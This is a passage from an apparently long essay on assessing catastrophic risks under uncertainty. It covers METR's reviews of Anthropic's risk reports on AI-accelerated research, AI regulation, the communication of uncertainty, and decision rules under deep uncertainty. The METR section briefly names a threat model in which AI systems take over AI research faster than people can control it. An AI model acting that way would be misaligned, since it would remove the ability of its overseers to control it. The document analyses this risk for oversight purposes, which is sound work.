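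Assessors can also vary each input to see whether the result changes. If an input hardly affects the result, an error in it does little harm. Assessors can also compare models that different teams have built in different ways. Two models' estimates of annual losses may differ by a factor of ten, yet both may show that the same safeguard would help most. This agreement is weaker evidence if both teams relied on the same data.

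These checks show whether a model is consistent and whether some of its parts are accurate, but they cannot reveal a missing scenario. Workshop participants therefore wanted each model to come with a list of its assumptions, the evidence for each, and how confident the modellers are. They mostly thought that a fixed timetable for revisions was not enough, and that events such as the release of a much stronger AI system should also prompt a revision.

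### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed that any AI developer has published. One danger they cover is that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up until people can no longer control it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's discussion of this danger in its February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, its wording, and people's poor record of answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it. In an updated review, METR noted that Anthropic's report depended heavily on nonpublic evidence.

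For the August report, METR's access varied by subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR had much more access for its work on research acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment for this work.

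#### A disputed factor of two

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

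The public sentence understated the uncertainty. Readers could not tell that the estimate was close to two, or that the company thought it might already be above two. A few more words would have corrected this without revealing any trade secrets.

METR's own estimate, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the figures behind it:

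| Measure of the speed-up | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 both unsurprising |
| Growth in Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

If the interval in the second row describes a roughly bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above two. The third row shows that the choice of method adds further uncertainty. Benchmark scores were therefore not enough to establish whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but called this guess substantially uncertain.

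#### The redacted evidence

The figures in the table are the part of the case that METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing the details might increase the danger METR was assessing. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

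The agreement reduced the damage by letting METR state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress should demand the full report, which would let people with a public duty check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

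The redacted material is unretrieved evidence for the public, because METR has seen it and the public has not. But access to it would not answer every question. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. How long the speed-up will last is a true gap in the evidence.

#### A threshold met by expectation

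Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

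On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what the company had observed from current models. Anthropic could therefore act without settling whether the current speed-up was 1.9 or 2.1. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, especially when the data behind it are secret. The announcement did not address METR's question of whether the company should have treated the threshold as met in the summer.

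### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now shape what large AI developers must document.

| Rule | Evidence | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Model tests, risk modelling and risk estimates, using "state of the art" methods | A safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests and estimates |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | No required range or probability, but developers must describe and justify redactions |
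| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | No set way of expressing it |

The EU Code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It comes closest to dealing with the problems above, because its safety margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Its weakness, as Jackson and colleagues point out, is that it does not define "state of the art", and specialists do not agree on what the phrase means. A company that built a detailed risk model and one that wrote a few pages of argument could both claim to have met the standard.

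California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no minimum likelihood for such an event before a developer must act. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made reasonably and in good faith. The news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

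The deadlines for reporting incidents should improve the thinnest of the four kinds of evidence. The record will still be incomplete, because developers can report only what they notice, and the rules may not cover smaller developers or people who run freely available models on their own computers.

### The case for and against numbers

The best argument for putting numbers on these risks is that people can see where they disagree, as Farquhar and colleagues argued about pathogen research. Two experts may both write that AI "significantly" helps attackers when one means a 20 per cent increase and the other a tenfold increase. Events can also prove a number wrong. METR could challenge Anthropic's public account of its research because the company had given a figure. If Anthropic had written only that research was "significantly faster", there would have been nothing to compare with 1.97.

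Numbers also let assessors compare AI with other industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues hope regulators will eventually be able to set similar limits on expected harm from AI.

The case against numerical estimates is that the evidence is too poor to support them and that people will forget this. People tend to keep repeating a figure even if it is weak, as with supervolcanic eruptions. A detailed model can make this worse, since thousands of simulations look like thousands of observations. A company could also choose the scenarios that give a low total and present that total as the whole risk. Even careful researchers can easily produce a wrong number. In the cyber models, the shape of a few distributions made AI seem to reduce espionage.

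As with pathogen research, an assessment that left out the numbers would still rely on guesses. The dispute is better settled separately for each use of the estimates. Estimates of single steps are already good enough to help people decide which defence to strengthen or which study to run next, because a mistake there wastes some effort and later evidence can correct it. A claim that a system's total risk is below some limit needs much more evidence. An aircraft manufacturer can support such a claim with records of how its parts fail and a fairly complete list of what can go wrong in flight, but AI developers have no equivalent of either.

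## Reporting uncertainty and deciding before the gaps are closed

Assessors usually have to report while some questions are still open. Many decision-makers will read only the summary, so the main uncertainties have to appear there. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study complained that its summary described the full study poorly.

The rapid assessments of Canada's public health agency are a good model. Anand and colleagues describe reports that rate likelihood and impact, each with its own level of uncertainty and a short reason. The agency considers the impact on infected people and on the whole population separately, since the two can differ widely. Ebola would be terrible for an infected traveller but might not spread, whereas seasonal influenza is mild for most people but can overwhelm hospitals. The reports also list assumptions and knowledge gaps, and the agency decides in advance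 which events, such as a rise in severe cases, should prompt it to consider a new assessment.

In the invented laboratory, suppose the university has given the cabinet and the room separate power supplies, so the estimate is back to about one escape per million years. The team can list what it still does not know in a gap register:

| Open question | Type of gap | Assumption in the estimate | Effect if the assumption is wrong | Next step |
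| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How well do cabinets work after ten years? | True gap | As well as new ones | Risk up to 100 times higher | Test old cabinets, or replace them earlier |
| How often do the air filters leak? | Unretrieved evidence, in hospital records | 6 in 1,000 | About 6 times higher if leaks are 10 times as common | Read the records |
| Will exposed workers report it at once? | True gap | The emergency response fails 1 time in 10 | Up to 10 times higher | Run drills and protect people who report |

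The effects multiply, so if all three assumptions fail as badly as the table allows, the laboratory would have an escape about every 160 years. That is very unlikely, but any one row could raise the risk well above two in a million per year, the top of the team's original range. The table doesn't need a separate row for understated uncertainty, because readers can compare the existing rows with the stated range. The team should also say what would lead it to reopen the assessment, such as a leak from the same model of cabinet elsewhere or a plan to work on a more dangerous organism.

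### Words and numbers

Many organisations report likelihood in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as at most 10 per cent. A 2014 study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public in 24 countries interprets such terms. People thought the terms meant probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

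Verbal scales are even less suitable for catastrophic risks. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1 per cent, so it applies equally to a disaster with a chance of 1 in 200 and one with a chance of 1 in a billion. Verbal ratings also cannot be multiplied to find the probability of a chain of events. The Canadian assessors rate a chain no higher than its least likely step, which is sound as an upper limit. But suppose three independent safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. Each failure is rated "very unlikely", and all three failing together gets the same rating, even though its probability is one in a million and a fourth safeguard would reduce it further without changing the rating.

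Numbers should therefore come first, with words to explain them.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Scientists and journalists often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

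| Added to the figure | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A numerical range | −0.15 standard deviations | −0.03 |
| A vague verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The change of −0.03 was too small to distinguish from zero. Van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test in a news story on the BBC's website, with 1,531 readers. Those who saw the unemployment figure of 3.9 per cent with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought it less certain than other readers did, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much.

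Other studies are less reassuring. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites one in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing COVID-19 deaths forecast as a range instead of a single number. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25 to 49 per cent of participants in several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it to mean the opposite.

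These findings are hard to apply to catastrophic risks. The unemployment range extended only 5 per cent either side of the estimate, while a range for a new technology may span a factor of 1,000. Doubling the width of the range also did not make the figure seem much more uncertain to participants. Assessors should probably explain what a wide range means for the decision, since readers may not work it out. Readers should also trust a number somewhat less if the evidence behind it is poor.

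### Six hazards with unequal evidence

Comparing hazards is harder when assessors know far more about some than about others. In 2022, the US Congress required an assessment of six threats to civilisation over the next 30 years. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), produced by the research organisation RAND in response, reports the likelihood of each hazard next to the quality of the evidence.

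| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that such eruptions happen, but an incomplete geological record |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Traces of past impacts, and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
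| Warming above 4 °C | Below 1% | Robust forecasts for the near term, less certain for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues focus on how each catastrophe could unfold, which shows where somebody could intervene, rather than on probabilities. They thought the evidence on several hazards was too sparse to estimate probabilities, and that even structured elicitation would probably fall short for very new ones. They also thought ranking such different processes by probability would hide more than it revealed. They warn that low confidence in an outcome does not mean the outcome is improbable, though it is easy to read a table like this one that way.

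The amount of literature turned out to be a poor guide to the quality of evidence. In the main database RAND's team searched, it found 88 papers on catastrophic risk from AI and only 16 on supervolcanoes, yet it could put a figure on the volcanoes. (Readers should also know that the report reverses the usual terms, calling uncertainty "aleatory" if research could reduce it and "epistemic" if nobody can know the answer.)

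Leaving out probabilities makes it harder for officials to divide a budget. They can see from the table that a supereruption is nearly 700 times as likely as the impact of a 3-kilometre asteroid, but not whether AI deserves more money than either. A rough range, labelled as weak, would usually be more useful than no figure, although the entry for nuclear war shows that the gain may not be large. Willis and colleagues match the response to the evidence instead. They recommend ordinary emergency planning for hazards that are well understood and limited in extent, such as small asteroids. For AI and engineered pandemics, they recommend strategies that work tolerably well in many possible futures.

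### Decision rules that give different answers

Suppose the university can permit all the planned work in the laboratory at once, permit it in stages, starting with harmless organisms, or refuse to open the laboratory. Either the safeguards are sound or they share a hidden fault. The payoffs below, in invented units, combine the value of the research with the harm from escapes.

| Choice | Safeguards sound | Hidden fault | Expected value if a fault has a 1% chance | Largest regret |
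| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full permission | 100 | −1,000 | 89 | 1,000 |
| Permission in stages | 60 | −40 | 59 | 40 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

**Expected value** weights each payoff by its probability. Full permission has the highest expected value when the chance of a fault is 1 per cent, but not when it exceeds 4 per cent. A team with only one manufacturer's test can hardly distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance.

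Precaution has many versions. The mildest is only that a lack of full certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection. The strictest version is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means refusal. Because this rule ignores probability, it would still mean refusal if the chance of a fault were one in a billion. The result also depends on what counts as an outcome of refusing. Willis and colleagues note that precautions can themselves create risk by preventing beneficial work. Refusal would no longer score zero if an epidemic arrived that the laboratory could have helped to stop.

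**Minimax regret** picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. Refusing a sound laboratory forgoes 100 units, and fully permitting a faulty one is 1,000 units worse than refusing it. Permission in stages is never more than 40 units below the best choice, so it wins. The rule needs no probabilities, but adding an option that it rejects can oddly change its choice among the others, which is a weakness. Suppose somebody proposes a much larger laboratory, worth 1,200 units if sound and −5,000 if faulty. The rule rejects the proposal, but including it raises the largest regret to 1,140 for stages and 1,100 for full permission, so full permission now wins.

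**Robust decision-making** tests each option in many scenarios and looks for one that does acceptably in nearly all of them. For example, suppose the chance of a fault is 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and a fault under full permission would lose 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units. Full permission has the highest expected value in six of the nine scenarios, but in the other three its expected value is negative, as low as −910. Permission in stages is best in those three, and its expected value is at least 50 in all nine. An analyst who gave the nine scenarios equal weight and used expected value would also choose stages. The main difference is that the analyst would need good grounds for the weights, while robust decision-making doesn't use them.

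In practice the choice of rule may matter less than this example suggests. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 things a government might need to do in an AI emergency, then ranked them under five rules. They found that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of the rules, and suggest that if this holds up, a government could start preparing before it has settled how much risk to accept. Much of the agreement arose because four of the five rules required only that an action be at least moderately effective. Under the fifth, which counted only actions that would stop the crisis, mobilising institutions dropped from near the top and qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios.

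### Permission in stages

Staged permission did well above because the −40 payoff was based on the assumption that the early stage would reveal any fault before the dangerous work began. Suppose it reveals only half of the faults, and the university grants full permission and loses 1,000 whenever a fault is missed. The average payoff with a fault then falls to −520, and minimax regret favours refusal.

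A trial period without failures is therefore not enough. If a fault appears about once in ten years, a two-year trial has less than a 20 per cent chance of revealing it. The university would do better to provoke failures, for example by cutting the power or spilling a harmless marker substance. It should also decide beforehand which results would allow the next stage and which would end the project. Otherwise, staff and funding will already depend on the laboratory when the results arrive, and people will be tempted to explain away a bad one.

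The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are a form of staging. Mengesha and colleagues call them "if-then commitments" and point out that nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold. But the thresholds differ widely between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Regulators who wanted to rely on these commitments would need the power to check them.

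### Who should bear the burden of missing evidence

When the evidence cannot settle a question, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. There is a strong argument for placing that burden on whoever wants to introduce the technology, because they expect to profit from it, usually hold most of the evidence, and can pay for tests. If missing evidence counted in their favour, they would benefit from not looking for it, as a laboratory would if it kept a clean record by never testing its workers' blood.

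Opponents of a strict burden of proof argue that it amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove a technology safe. It also favours large organisations that can afford years of studies. Rejecting a new technology or facility often means continuing to use an old one. If the government had abandoned the animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, for example, the work might have continued in the ageing one on Plum Island.

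Under the European product-liability defence described earlier, a producer may escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time. The defence protects innovation, but the injured person then bears the loss.

It seems fairer to divide the burden of providing evidence according to the type of gap. If a developer holds evidence and will not share it, assessors should assume, within reason, that it is unfavourable until they see it. If nobody has the evidence and the possible harm is severe, widespread and hard to reverse, the developer should pay for the research, but somebody independent should carry it out. If the harm would be small and reversible, it is reasonable to ask critics for evidence first. In either case, the developer should have to show that the risk is below a stated limit, not that it is zero.

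AI companies have already accepted a small part of this burden. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models anyway, but added extra safeguards because of this uncertainty.

### The evidence dilemma

More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report focuses on what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

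The evidence also goes out of date. The report, published in February, covers research from before December 2025. It estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By June, METR could no longer establish an upper limit on the software ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A government that had waited for the report before acting would have relied on evidence about weaker systems.

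Some critics see the demand for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. Stephen Casper, one of the report's writers, and two colleagues argued this in 2025, citing the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries as precedents. TEPCO's request for further study of the tsunami risk also delayed action. Even a sincere demand for evidence can have this effect, especially if the people making it also control access to the evidence.

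Acting on a mistaken picture is also dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues recall that influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, and they worked badly when COVID-19 arrived. Planning for a wider range of diseases might have helped, but better evidence about influenza would not have.

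Governments can avoid part of the dilemma by starting with measures that produce evidence or are easy to undo, such as incident reporting and access for outside testers. For more burdensome measures, they can set a date for the decision and say what they will do if the evidence is still missing by then. Anyone who requests more research should say which result would change the decision, because if no result would, the request only causes delay.

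### Speculative risks and dangerous remedies

The opposite worry is that a vivid but poorly supported danger can justify almost anything. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, direct this criticism at researchers who study threats to humanity's survival. One of their targets is an expected-value argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ people. Then reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth

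0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives.

A number that large outweighs any ordinary benefit, and nobody can measure so small a reduction in risk. The result depends entirely on two guesses and on the moral view that possible future people count as much as living ones. Cremer and Kemp object that the arithmetic makes such judgements look more objective than they are.

Cremer and Kemp are also concerned about the danger that a remedy can create, which they call "response risk". Bostrom has argued that some future technologies could be so destructive that only extreme surveillance and policing would prevent a catastrophe. An authoritarian government could take over such a system. Some readers regard the proposal as a thought experiment, but Cremer and Kemp reply that Bostrom published it in a policy journal and promoted it to a wide audience. In the 2024 version of their paper, they conclude that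 research on existential risk currently carries a high level of response risk.

Cremer and Kemp's proposed safeguards include public deliberation about which risks are worth taking and a plausibility threshold to keep far-fetched dangers from absorbing attention. The threshold is the weaker idea. They define "plausible" as consistent with background knowledge, and even vacuum decay in a particle collider meets that definition. A stricter threshold, based on the amount of data, would exclude new technologies because they are new. The amount of data also doesn't measure the size of a risk, which weakens their complaint that researchers often rank AI above climate change despite having far more data on the climate. A better test is whether a warning describes a specific mechanism with steps that critics can check, as the mirror-life warning did.

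The critics also ask why researchers who consider AI so dangerous rarely propose to stop developing it, and suggest that bans and moratoriums may be more practical than trying to build safer technologies first. They are not arguing for doing less in general, but they oppose letting a small group with unusual values choose the remedy for everyone.

Some defenders of this research answer that the probability of an AI disaster is far from tiny, so justifying action doesn't require astronomical numbers. Cremer and Kemp accept that this would avoid the problem for AI if the estimates could be trusted, but it does not settle what to do about dangers that are improbable. For those, assessors can at least assess the remedy as rigorously as the danger. For example, a proposal for mass surveillance to prevent engineered pandemics needs its own event tree. One branch should cover a government using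 the system against its opponents, for which there is plenty of historical data, unlike for most branches in this field.
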